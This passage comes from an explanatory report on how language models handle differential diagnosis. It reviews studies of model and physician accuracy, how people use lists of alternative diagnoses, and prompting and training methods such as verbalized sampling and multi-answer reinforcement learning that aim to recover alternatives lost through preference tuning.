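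The 83% includes responses in which the model correctly endorsed the clinician's own list, so it doesn't mean that the model suggested a new diagnosis each time. But the physicians found at least some new diagnostic insight in 94% of responses. They also found that the clinicians' first notes left out a critical diagnosis in 230 consultations (16%), and they classed 37 of the model's responses (2.5%) as potentially harmful because they left one out. The last two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the model could build on the clinicians' notes.

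Clinicians made no changes in response to the model in 62% of consultations. They fully or partly adopted 67 of the 115 responses that reviewers considered potentially harmful, although follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. The study had no comparison group without the model, so it can't show whether the model helped patients.

### Results from the second half of 2026

In newer studies, models still do better than doctors on the leading diagnosis. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared Doctorina, a medical AI system, with physicians and general models in primary care. Doctorina's leading diagnosis matched the reference in 82.0% of cases, compared with 57.0% for the physicians. Reviewers scored the general models separately on 150 cases. Kimi matched the reference in 78.7% of cases, Opus in 74.0%, GPT in 70.7% and Gemini in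 66.7%.

The ranking differed on the same study's broader measure, which appears to accept either the reference diagnosis or another condition on the reference differential. Physicians scored 85.0%, below Kimi (91.3%) and Opus (90.0%) but above GPT (82.0%) and Gemini (78.7%). If the measure does work this way, when physicians missed the reference diagnosis, they still named another condition on the differential 65% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT and 36% for Gemini. A single plausible diagnosis would also get full credit, so a high score wouldn't show that a model had offered alternatives.

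In October 2026, Microsoft reported results for MAI-DxO, a system that simulates a panel of medical experts and works through a case step by step. It was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026). WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) gives its accuracy as 83%. MAI-DxO also chose tests with lower estimated costs, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

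These results suggest that a system can gather evidence well if its developers organize the process. That is compatible with the poor results on CLIMB, where each model had to decide for itself what to ask. Someone who types a question into an ordinary assistant doesn't get the simulated panel. The newest models that Kesmen and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 and Gemini-3.8-Flash, also already have stronger successors, so the comparison may have changed.

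### What these studies reveal about preference tuning

Nearly all the models in these studies were finished assistants, so a poor differential could come from pretraining, SFT, preference tuning or the prompt. Handler and colleagues propose that training data may contain clearer examples of emergencies than of questions with too little information. The blood-cancer researchers suggest that models learn mostly from complete cases and so get little practice at asking for missing facts. Neither group tested its explanation by training a model differently.

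Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran the closest clinical experiment on preference tuning, published in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*. They trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on about 4,100 medical exam questions. The models had to write an answer instead of choosing an option, and physicians graded their answers to 410 new questions. The table shows the share of correct answers.

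| Model | Before this training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7% | 28% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 22% | 33% | 40% |

DPO made single answers more accurate than SFT alone had, which is evidence against the idea that preference tuning simply makes a model worse at medicine. But in this experiment, the preferred response was the official correct answer and the rejected one was a wrong option chosen at random, so raters' taste for familiar text or confident wording could not directly affect the pairs.

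The experiment also can't show how tuning affected alternative diagnoses, because Savage and colleagues graded one answer to each question and did not ask for a differential. They started from models that had already been instruction-tuned, so the "before" column doesn't show how a base model performs.

The training pairs could have made differentials better or worse. If the correct answer to an exam question is appendicitis and the rejected option is a kidney stone, DPO teaches the model to prefer appendicitis for that patient. This may help the model learn which findings separate the two conditions. It could also teach the model to dismiss a kidney stone in similar cases where a physician would keep it on the list. Single-answer accuracy would rise with the first effect and could also rise with the second.

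None of the studies described here compares a model's differentials before and after preference tuning, and no such study seems to have been published. Puri and colleagues compared training methods on patient descriptions, but they used RLVR, not preference tuning. We therefore can't tell from the clinical evidence whether preference tuning removes plausible diagnoses or, if it does, how many.

Researchers could test this with the copies of Olmo 3 that its developers saved before and after DPO. They could give each copy the same cases many times, both with a request for a differential and with an ordinary patient's question. They could limit the length of the lists and compare them with several physicians' lists, to measure lost alternatives without rewarding padding. The ordinary question matters because most of the favourable results here come from prompts that asked for a differential.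 Finished assistants can produce useful alternatives on request, so training has not erased them all, but a patient who asks only "What is causing this pain?" may never see them.

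## What people do when given several possibilities

Naming a second diagnosis doesn't guarantee a better decision, because the reader still has to choose. In the running case, a list of appendicitis (50%) and a kidney stone (30%) contains the true cause for 80% of such patients. A reader who picked from the list at random would be right 40% of the time, and one who always picked appendicitis would be right 50% of the time, the same as a reader told only "appendicitis". To do better, the reader has to add knowledge the assistant lacked, such as a test result. Physicians usually have more to add than patients do.

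### Physicians

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) gave 20 US specialists in internal medicine 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two physicians with similar experience worked on each case, and both began by writing a list of three to ten diagnoses without help. One, chosen at random, then revised the list using internet search and reference works. The other could use those resources and AMIE, a Google language model tuned for medical reasoning, which offered its own ten diagnoses and answered questions. Other specialists, who had read the full case reports, judged the lists without knowing who had written them.

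| Source of the list | Correct diagnosis on the list | Correct diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without help | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Physicians with search | 44.5% | 24.3% |
| Physicians with AMIE | 51.8% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

Compared with search, AMIE helped physicians include the right diagnosis in their lists more often, by about 7 percentage points. It hardly helped them rank that diagnosis first, with an advantage of less than 1 point, or about three cases out of 302.

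The 7-point gap probably understates how much AMIE added to the lists. Physicians using AMIE added the correct diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, compared with 37 and 12 for those using search. These counts imply that the AMIE group started at about 31% and the search group at about 36%, so AMIE added about 21 points and search about 8. Lists written with AMIE were slightly longer (an average of 7.6 diagnoses, compared with 6.9), which gave them more chances to be right. But specialists also rated them as more appropriate, so the extra diagnoses weren't just padding.

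Physicians who used AMIE still did worse than AMIE alone. McDuff and colleagues report that the physicians tended to keep their first list of diagnoses, and suggest that having to write it before seeing the model's list may have strengthened this tendency. Physicians also filtered out suggestions they considered wrong, and may have discarded some correct ones.

A later study found a larger improvement in the final diagnosis. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 42 orthopaedic physicians in China to diagnose 40 written cases, each of a different rare disease. The physicians then saw one leading diagnosis and five alternatives from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a warning that these might be wrong, and diagnosed the same cases again. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 69% for mid-career physicians and from 59%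 to 83% for senior ones. Of 1,680 pairs of answers, 435 changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong.

The alternatives can't explain much of this improvement, because the model's leading diagnosis was correct in 36 of the 40 cases. Physicians who copied it every time would have scored 90%. Even if all 42 physicians were wrong on the other four cases, that would account for only 168 of the 437 answers that stayed wrong. In at least 269 instances, a physician saw the correct diagnosis at the top of the model's response and gave a different one. The study also had no control group, and physicians answered both rounds on the same day, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the cases a second time.

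In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 medical students, those who used a language model chose the correct leading diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the control group. But this trial, like the other two, compared having a model's help with not having it. To find out whether the alternatives themselves help, researchers would have to show some physicians only the model's leading diagnosis and others the full list.

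### Lists with a guaranteed hit rate

Researchers have come closer to that comparison in labelling tasks that need no medical training. They use conformal prediction, which lists more answers when the model is less certain. In the simplest version, researchers take cases with known answers and record the probability the model assigned to the right answer in each. They choose a cutoff that the right answer reached in, say, 90% of those cases, with a small correction for the number of cases. For each new case, they list every answer that reaches the cutoff.

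With a cutoff of 25%, the list for the patient in the running case would contain appendicitis and a kidney stone. If another patient had a 95% chance of appendicitis, that patient's list would contain only appendicitis. At least 90% of lists should include the right answer, provided the new cases resemble the old ones. The guarantee holds on average over all cases, so the rate can be lower for a particular group of patients.

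In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial with 450 people. Each participant did one of three tasks: recognizing objects shown for a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in Reddit comments, or classifying names in sentences. Some had no help, some always saw three suggested labels, and some saw a conformal list that was about as likely overall to include the correct label. Participants were more accurate with the conformal lists than with the fixed lists in all three tasks.

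On the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal lists and 55.4% with fixed ones. The model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting it. The conformal lists contained the right label in 91.8% of cases, so people picked it at most 64% of the time when it was there. To match the model, they would have had to pick it about 73% of the time. On the object task, people were more accurate than the model's first choice even without help, and the conformal lists made them more accurate still.

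In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label photographs, many of them distorted by effects such as blur or frost. Participants saw no predictions, one prediction with its probability, ten predictions with their probabilities, or a conformal list. On distorted images that were still easy for the model, people did best with a single prediction. They were right 89.6% of the time, compared with 85.7% with ten predictions and 79.5% with the conformal list.

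The order reversed when the model was often wrong. On hard distorted images with conformal lists averaging 30 labels, people were right 45% of the time with the list, 36% with ten predictions and 17% with one. People with no predictions were right 24% of the time, so seeing a single unreliable prediction was worse than seeing none. On images that were even harder for the model, where the lists averaged 91 labels, people did about equally well with the list (51%) and with no predictions (52%).

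These results support giving one answer when it is very likely to be right and alternatives when it isn't. However, the participants were members of the public labelling pictures and text, whereas a physician reading a differential diagnosis can order a test before choosing.

### Members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people without medical training. In this Oxford-led trial, 1,298 UK adults read scenarios ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a health website.

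When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average, while people who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used the models. The models alone were right about what to do 56.3% of the time, and people who used them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

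In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and only seven of those 16 users supplied more later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, much less often than when they were given the full scenario.

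Users then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. The researchers had asked for every relevant condition and did not penalize wrong ones, so users gained nothing by shortening the list. Two users explained their choices as if the model were a person, and one of them said it had seemed confident, which fits the earlier finding that readers rely heavily on confident wording.

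The trial doesn't show that a single answer would have been better, because Bean and colleagues didn't vary how many conditions the models suggested. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but developers can't safely assume that this would solve the problem. When the researchers replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

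### How people judge an adviser who admits doubt

An adviser might leave out alternatives for fear of losing the other person's trust. In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, some doctors expected that admitting uncertainty would worry patients and weaken their trust, while others expected it to reassure them and strengthen their trust.

*Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty* (Bhise, Meyer and Menon, 2018) reports a small experiment in which 71 parents read one of three descriptions of a doctor discussing a child's abdominal pain. The doctor was "not sure" of the diagnosis, named a most likely diagnosis, or listed several diseases that could be the cause. Parents who read "not sure" thought the doctor less competent, trusted the doctor less and were less inclined to follow the advice than parents who read either of the other descriptions.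 With about 24 parents in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference between the list and the single likely diagnosis.

In a newer experiment, Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, showed 111 members of the UK public two videos of a consultation about either headaches or a change in bowel habits. The doctor expressed several kinds of uncertainty in one video and none in the other. An estimated 64% of people would prefer the uncertain version, although it raised worry by 1.14 points on a ten-point scale. Trust, satisfaction and the stated likelihood of returning if symptoms persisted did not change significantly. The participants were older and better educated than the general public, and they were imagining a consultation, so their answers may not predict what real patients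 would do.

Earlier results are also mixed. Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues (2022) reviewed 19 studies in *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*. In one, with 550 British patients, statements such as "I don't know" were associated with less confidence in the doctor, but patients accepted or even welcomed hearing that the doctor needed to find out more. An American study with 100 doctors found no link between admitting uncertainty and lower ratings. In another, admitting uncertainty went with higher patient satisfaction only when the doctor also gave information and involved patients in the decision.

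Leaving out the alternatives can harm patients in ways that a satisfaction survey won't detect. The review *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* describes patients whose cancer was diagnosed late. Their family doctors had often given them a working diagnosis of something harmless without discussing what else it could be. Because researchers chose these patients for their late diagnoses, we can't tell how often such a discussion would have led to an earlier diagnosis.

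### Length, order, probabilities and next steps

Shorter lists seem easier to use, though the evidence is weak. When Cresswell and colleagues lengthened the emotion lists from 2.49 to 2.77 labels on average, people's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. People did about equally well on lists of the same length in both versions. Accuracy was lower in the longer version because fewer of its lists had only one label. Hard cases also tend to get longer lists, so low accuracy with a long list doesn't prove that the length caused the errors.

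Lists that guarantee a high hit rate can also contain many poor suggestions. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal lists with the sets of labels several experts gave to the same images of cervical cells. The conformal lists reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

Readers of a list without probabilities have to guess how much weight each item deserves. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that the best way to use a conformal list is not well defined. A reader who knows that the list has a 90% chance of containing the answer still doesn't know how to divide that 90% among the items. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the probabilities shown with ten predictions may explain why people did better with them than with conformal lists on easy distorted images, even though both displays were equally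 likely to include the right label. On the hardest images, however, only about 20% of the ten-item lists contained the right label, and people who saw them did much worse than people with no predictions. Probabilities probably help only when they are well calibrated, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of probabilities because the displays also differed in length.

There is even less evidence about the effect of order. None of these experiments varied which item came first while keeping the items and their probabilities the same, so we don't know how much readers favour the first diagnosis because of its position.

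None of these studies tested the effect of attaching a next step to each possibility, although a useful differential diagnosis includes the evidence that would distinguish the conditions. Next steps could matter most for lay people, who chose poorly among the suggested conditions in the Oxford-led trial. A patient who can't tell appendicitis from a kidney stone could still act on advice to be examined today and have a urine test.

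## Recovering alternatives by prompting and repeated sampling

A person who suspects that an assistant has left something out can ask the same question again or ask for several answers at once. Asking again works only if the assistant is still fairly likely to give the missing answer. Asking for several answers often works better, although the list may be less accurate than a single answer.

### The price of asking again

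Repeated sampling can recover an alternative answer without recovering its original probability. If an answer has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When a kidney stone has a probability of 30%, nine attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it. In the earlier example of typicality bias, tuning cut that probability to 4.4%, so a 95% chance requires about 66 attempts. Around 63 of those responses would name appendicitis and three would name a kidney stone. A reader who counted them would conclude that a stone was very unlikely, even though the base model had put it at 30%.

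Raising the temperature makes rare answers more common. At temperature t, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to sum to 1. If it could do this to whole diagnoses, a temperature of 6 would exactly undo the change in the typicality example, which raised the original probabilities to the sixth power. But no temperature would change the order of the diagnoses. In the earlier example where tuning moved the kidney stone ahead of appendicitis, a higher temperature would bring their probabilities closer together but leave the kidney stone ahead.

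Temperature acts on each token, so raising it also makes unsuitable words more likely. Suppose the best next token has a probability of 95%, another good one has 4.9%, and 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. At a temperature of 2, the unsuitable tokens would have a combined probability of about 86%, unless the software discarded unlikely tokens.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*. As the temperature rises, the upper limit on how much of the acceptable range a model can cover falls towards the share of all possible token sequences that are acceptable, which is tiny. In their simplified model, coverage often rises at first and then drops below its starting level. They conclude that temperature is a useful control only if training has already given the model broad coverage.

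A moderate increase in temperature can still help, and it nearly always improved coverage on VTC-Bench. But some tuned models would need a temperature far above any available setting, as with the GPT-4o probabilities that would have needed about 17. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests whether models can produce random numbers from a given distribution, likewise traced the lack of variety to the models' probabilities before any sampling.

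### Asking for a list with probabilities

Asking a model for a list makes it easier to get unlikely answers. Once the model has written "appendicitis", the next item has to be a different diagnosis, so it can easily be one the model would rarely give first.

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model to list, say, five responses and give each a numerical probability. The user or a program then draws one of the five according to those probabilities, or keeps them all. If more are needed, the program repeats the request, because the quality of the responses drops when a single list gets too long. The user can also ask only for responses with a probability below some threshold, such as 10%, and lower thresholds give more varied results.

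Zhang and colleagues argue that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any prompt. If asked for one joke, it gives the most typical joke, and if asked for a list, it gives a typical list. If asked for a distribution, it should give something close to the one it learned in pretraining. To check this, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large pretraining corpus. However, how often texts mention a disease is only a rough guide to how likely a patient is to have it.

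Drawing one response from the list restores variety across samples, but a person asking for advice would still see only one diagnosis, so the whole list is more useful to them. Zhang and colleagues kept all the responses in most of their tests and drew a single one only when simulating conversations.

The table compares an ordinary prompt, a request for a list, and a request for a list with probabilities. For the first three rows, people rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). For the last row, the researchers used each prompt to generate 1,000 mathematics problems, trained small models on them, and measured the models' accuracy on standard tests.

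| Task | Ordinary prompt | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Mathematics problems | 30.6% | 34.3% | 36.1% |

By an automatic measure, verbalized sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as ordinary prompting did. Asking for a plain list accounted for nearly all of the gain for jokes but made almost no difference for stories. The gains were 1.5 to 2 times greater for large models than for small ones. When models played people deciding how much to give to charity, verbalized sampling also brought the amounts closer to what real people had given.

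Only one of the main experiments used factual questions. It collected 100 responses to each of 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers, such as "Name a US state". Verbalized sampling produced a wider range of correct answers than the other prompts, and almost none of its answers were wrong. But these questions needed no reasoning, and every state is an equally good answer. A differential diagnosis is harder because the model has to work out which conditions fit the patient and how likely each one is.

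Other studies have found smaller benefits. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. In its first 100 answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% of the possible answers with the plain request and 89.3% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Adding probabilities to the plain request raised Llama's figure to 93.8% but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%. On these questions, asking for a list accounted for most of the coverage, and asking for probabilities added little. Very small models may gain very little from verbalized sampling. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it removed at most 12% of the avoidable error in matching a given distribution.

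The probabilities are more useful when someone wants to know how common each answer is. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural science tasks, found that the distributions models described tended to be closer to human data than those built from repeated answers. Jang and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4o could describe the spread of opinion in a survey better than it could reproduce it. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked a Llama model where travellers from Indianapolis might fly. When the model was asked for one destination at a time, its answers clustered on very few airports at both low and normal temperatures, while a single request for a distribution gave a broad spread. This test compared the two methods only with each other, so it doesn't show which was closer to real travel.

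The first diagnosis in a list can be less accurate than one given alone, as it was for the models that Puri and colleagues trained. Someone who wants alternatives may do better to ask an ordinary question first to get the leading diagnosis, and then ask what else could explain the symptoms.

### Asking for something new each time

Le Bronnec and Yokota found that chained generation, in which models see their earlier attempts and have to offer something different, helped on some VTC-Bench tasks but not others. The prompts didn't indicate which earlier attempts were right. The table shows the change in coverage compared with the same number of independent attempts, averaged over eight configurations of four models.

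| Task | Average change | Range | Configurations that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing molecules | +16.0% | −22.0% to +46.5% | 6 of 8 |
| Finding evidence | +8.3% | +3.9% to +13.6% | 8 of 8 |
| Writing tests that expose bugs | +0.7% | −2.9% to +5.4% | 4 of 8 |
| Diagnosing patients | −7.9% | −15.4% to +0.6% | 1 of 8 |
| Repairing software | −11.5% | −30.2% to −0.9% | 0 of 8 |

In diagnosis, the average share of suggestions that matched the physicians' list also fell, from 22% to 12%, probably because a patient has only a few plausible diagnoses. The first attempt could already list seven conditions, so asking for a different list pushed the model towards less likely ones. Independent attempts could repeat the obvious diagnoses and sometimes added a good one.

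Zhang and colleagues had better results with a version of verbalized sampling that asks for more answers in later turns. On the factual questions, it covered more of the correct answers than any other method. But those questions had many correct answers, so a model that had already named Texas and California could still correctly add Ohio. For the patient with abdominal pain, asking "What else could it be?" is useful once or twice, but after that the answers are increasingly likely to be padding.

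### Supplying randomness through a string

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) addresses a different problem. Models are bad at choosing randomly, even when they have the right probabilities. The method prompts the model to write a random string and then use it to choose an answer.

Suppose the model has to choose among the three diagnoses in the running case with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. It might write the string "k7Q". The ASCII codes for these characters are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 3. If remainders of 0 to 4 mean appendicitis, 5 to 7 mean a kidney stone, and 8 or 9 mean something else, the answer is appendicitis. Models often worked out this method for themselves, and they often used a more elaborate calculation for unequal probabilities.

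The string doesn't have to be perfectly random. Misaki and Akiba prove that, if the characters are independent and none is too biased, the bias in the final choice shrinks rapidly as the string gets longer. For example, if the remainder from each character is a total variation distance of 0.3 from uniform, each extra character multiplies the upper bound on the remaining bias by 0.6, so twenty characters would make the bias negligible.

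When five models had to choose among three options with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%, the string reduced the error in matching those probabilities by 85% to 99%. Two reasoning models came close to a real random number generator. On open-ended questions, the method produced an average of 6.2 distinct answers in eight responses from DeepSeek-R1, compared with 4.7 for a prompt that simply asked for a diverse answer. On questions about facts, the average rose from 4.1 to 6.0. When Sakana AI announced *String Seed of Thought*, it said the method beat the alternatives in all six categories of question, but in the paper's own results it tied with another method in two of them.

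String-seeded prompts could help a program that collects many responses but would not help someone who asks for advice once. Misaki and Akiba say that the method is not meant for questions with one correct answer, and that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may get the calculation wrong.

### Whether prompting can undo the loss

Zhang and colleagues argue that tuned models keep much of their variety and that the right prompt brings it out. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their study of Olmo 3 that the loss of variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, just by changing how people use the finished model. Their experiments tested different things, which may be why the conclusions seem to contradict each other.

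Karouzos and colleagues tried only one change in use, skipping the reasoning step. They asked for one answer at a time, not for lists or probabilities, so their experiment supports only the conclusion that skipping the reasoning doesn't solve the problem.

Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on saved copies of the open 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models and scored the variety of the generated poems from 0% to 100%. The base model scored 45.4%. With an ordinary prompt, the score was 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30% after every stage. The prompt made up for nearly all the variety that DPO had removed, but about a third of the base model's variety was still missing and had been lost by the end of SFT.

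Both groups can therefore be partly right. Training can make one answer dominate the responses to an ordinary question, as Karouzos and colleagues found, while a different question can still elicit other answers. But the score for verbalized sampling probably overstates the recovery. It includes poems from the same list, which tend to differ because the model can see the earlier ones as it writes, whereas the poems from ordinary prompts were independent. A fairer test would be to run both kinds of prompt on the saved copies of Olmo 3, using questions that call for advice.

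*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mixture of recoverable and missing alternatives in personal advice. The study used 1,280 situations posted on Reddit, with replies that other users had rated highly. A judge model classed 46.2% of the human replies as supportive reassurance. The others included blunt challenges and practical instructions. Reassurance made up 91.3% to 99.8% of replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In Olmo 3, it rose from 26.9% in the base model to 70.2% after SFT and 78.2% after DPO, then fell slightly to 74.0% after RLVR.

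The shift towards reassurance seems real, because it showed up in all three judge models' ratings of Olmo 3. The evidence that tuning narrowed Olmo 3 to one persona is weaker, because only one judge's ratings showed a decline in the overall variety of approaches. Popular Reddit replies aren't a standard of good advice, since users may upvote wit or cruelty.

Repeated sampling rarely recovered the missing approach. In situations where the human reply had challenged the writer, six attempts by the finished Olmo 3 Instruct model included a constructive challenge only 7.9% of the time. Giving the model a hint about the human reply's approach roughly tripled the success rate. So the model could write such replies more often than it did by default, but an ordinary user wouldn't have the human reply that the hint came from.

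### When an instruction no longer works

Dierking and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that training can leave a model unable to give an alternative answer even when directly told to. In their October 2026 experiments on everyday dilemmas, the side that models learned to favour came to dominate their ordinary answers, an effect the researchers call default collapse. They then described one of the two sides as a principle and told the models to answer according to it. A model passed the test on a question only if it could follow each side when told to.

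At first, the models passed the steerability test on most questions. As training continued, they got worse at taking the side they had not learned to favour, and when they failed, they chose the favoured side regardless of the instruction. This loss of steerability occurred with SFT, RLHF and DPO. In RLHF and DPO, it was greater when the KL penalty was weaker. It also extended to topics left out of the training.

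Steering might fail because a model refuses to take the other side or because it can't identify that side's answer. To find out which, Dierking and colleagues showed the models a description of one side and asked which of two answers expressed it. On most of the questions where steering failed, the models failed this recognition test too. Refusal explained only a small share of the failures.

The researchers then took Llama models that had almost entirely lost both abilities and trained them only on recognition questions. After a few updates, the models passed more than 90% of new questions on both tests, while their default answers stayed largely one-sided. This fast recovery suggests that the earlier training had not erased information about the other side from the models. But the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so practice on one may have helped directly with the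 other.

The multiple-choice format may also exaggerate the loss. The correct option in every training question took the same side, so a model could have learned to pick that side in any multiple-choice question, even one that asked which answer expressed the opposite view. Consistent with this, some models that no longer chose the other side's option could still argue for that side in their own words, although this ability also declined with more training.

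The training was deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues don't present it as representative of commercial assistants, which learn from many kinds of data. Current assistants can still write a differential diagnosis on request, and safety prompts in medicine made them commit to an answer too early less often. In those cases, prompting could still bring out the alternatives. To find out whether that remains true, a developer has to test the model with explicit requests for other views as well as ordinary questions, because two models with the same default answer can differ greatly in which alternatives they can still give.

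## Training models to keep and weigh several answers

A prompt can recover a missing answer only if the user suspects one is missing and the model can still produce it. Developers can instead change what training rewards. Some methods train a model to name several answers in one response, and others train it to vary its answers when people ask the same question many times. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on small open models, and few of the tests involved anything like expert advice.

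### Rewarding honest confidence

Plain RLVR ignores stated confidence. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which several of the same researchers developed before their work on multiple answers, subtracts a Brier penalty from the score for being right. Puri and colleagues give the reward as

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. Because the Brier penalty is smallest on average when the stated confidence equals p, the probability of being right, the model does best by stating p, and its average reward is then p². In the running case, "appendicitis, 50%" averages 0.25, compared with 0.05 for "appendicitis, 95%".

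The same formula shows why RLCR doesn't get the model to suggest a kidney stone again. Answering "A kidney stone, 30%" earns an average reward of only 0.3², or 0.09, so the model still gets the highest average reward by naming appendicitis every time. This fits the earlier result in which the version trained with a confidence term was well calibrated but gave the least varied answers.

### Several diagnoses in one response

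Multi-Answer RL, the method that Puri and colleagues propose, asks the model for exactly K different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is

reward = Σ cᵢ − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

The first sum gives one point for each valid answer, and the second term is the average Brier penalty. A format rule cancels the whole reward if any two answers are the same. For questions with only one right answer, the model also loses a separate reward for correct formatting if its confidences add up to more than 100%. A simpler version leaves out the confidences and the Brier penalty.

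Suppose a model answers the running case with appendicitis at 50%, a kidney stone at 30% and diverticulitis at 20%, and the patient turns out to have a kidney stone. The response earns 1 point for including the kidney stone and loses (0.5² + 0.7² + 0.2²)/3, or 0.26, so its reward is 0.74. Under RLCR, a response of "appendicitis, 95%" would earn −0.90 for the same patient.

When the valid set is a whole differential diagnosis, the penalty trains the model to state how likely each condition is to be on the reference list, rather than how likely the patient is to have it. If the set contains appendicitis, a kidney stone, diverticulitis and Crohn's disease, all three answers count as correct. The response earns 3 points and loses (0.5² + 0.7² + 0.8²)/3, or 0.46, for a reward of 2.54. It would have earned the full 3 points by putting 100% on each diagnosis. A condition's chance of being on the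 list can be far higher than the chance that the patient has it, so a patient who read "kidney stone, 95%" would be badly misled.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with K set to 3 on 25,000 synthetic patients from DDXPlus, a dataset in which each patient has a reference differential. For comparison, they sampled the single-answer models three times and also asked them for a list without further training. The token counts in the table cover all three answers.

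| Training and prompt | Average correct | First diagnosis correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, sampled three times | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| Single answer, asked for a list | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
| Multi-answer | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| Single answer with confidence, sampled three times | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1,378 |
| Single answer with confidence, asked for a list | 0.49 | 0.32 | 703 |
| Multi-answer with confidences | 0.77 | 0.43 | 510 |

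Without confidences, the average rose by 0.17. Asking for a list accounted for 0.05 of this and the new training for the other 0.12. Nearly all of the saving in tokens came from the list format, because three separate responses repeat much of the same reasoning. Over 30 answers to the same case, the multi-answer model named about eight different diagnoses, compared with about four for the single-answer model.

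The drop in the accuracy of the first diagnosis, from 0.50 to 0.42, also seems to come from the list format, since the single-answer model dropped to 0.42 when asked for a list. When the model also gave confidences, multi-answer training recovered about half of the accuracy lost to the list prompt. But the reward doesn't favor listing the most likely diagnosis first, because a correct diagnosis earns the same point in third place as in first. On programming problems, the accuracy of the first answer rose instead, from 0.29 to 0.49.

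"Average correct" could mean either the share of the three diagnoses that were correct or the number correct per list. The paper's formula implies that it is the share, but then the second and third diagnoses in the multi-answer lists must have been right about 97% of the time, while the first was right only 42% of the time. That makes sense only if the first diagnosis had to meet a stricter standard, such as matching the patient's actual disease. For the programming problems, the score must be the number correct, because it exceeds 1. If the same is true for the diagnoses, only about a quarter of them were correct. The improvement is real under either interpretation, but the lists would be far less useful if the score is the number correct.

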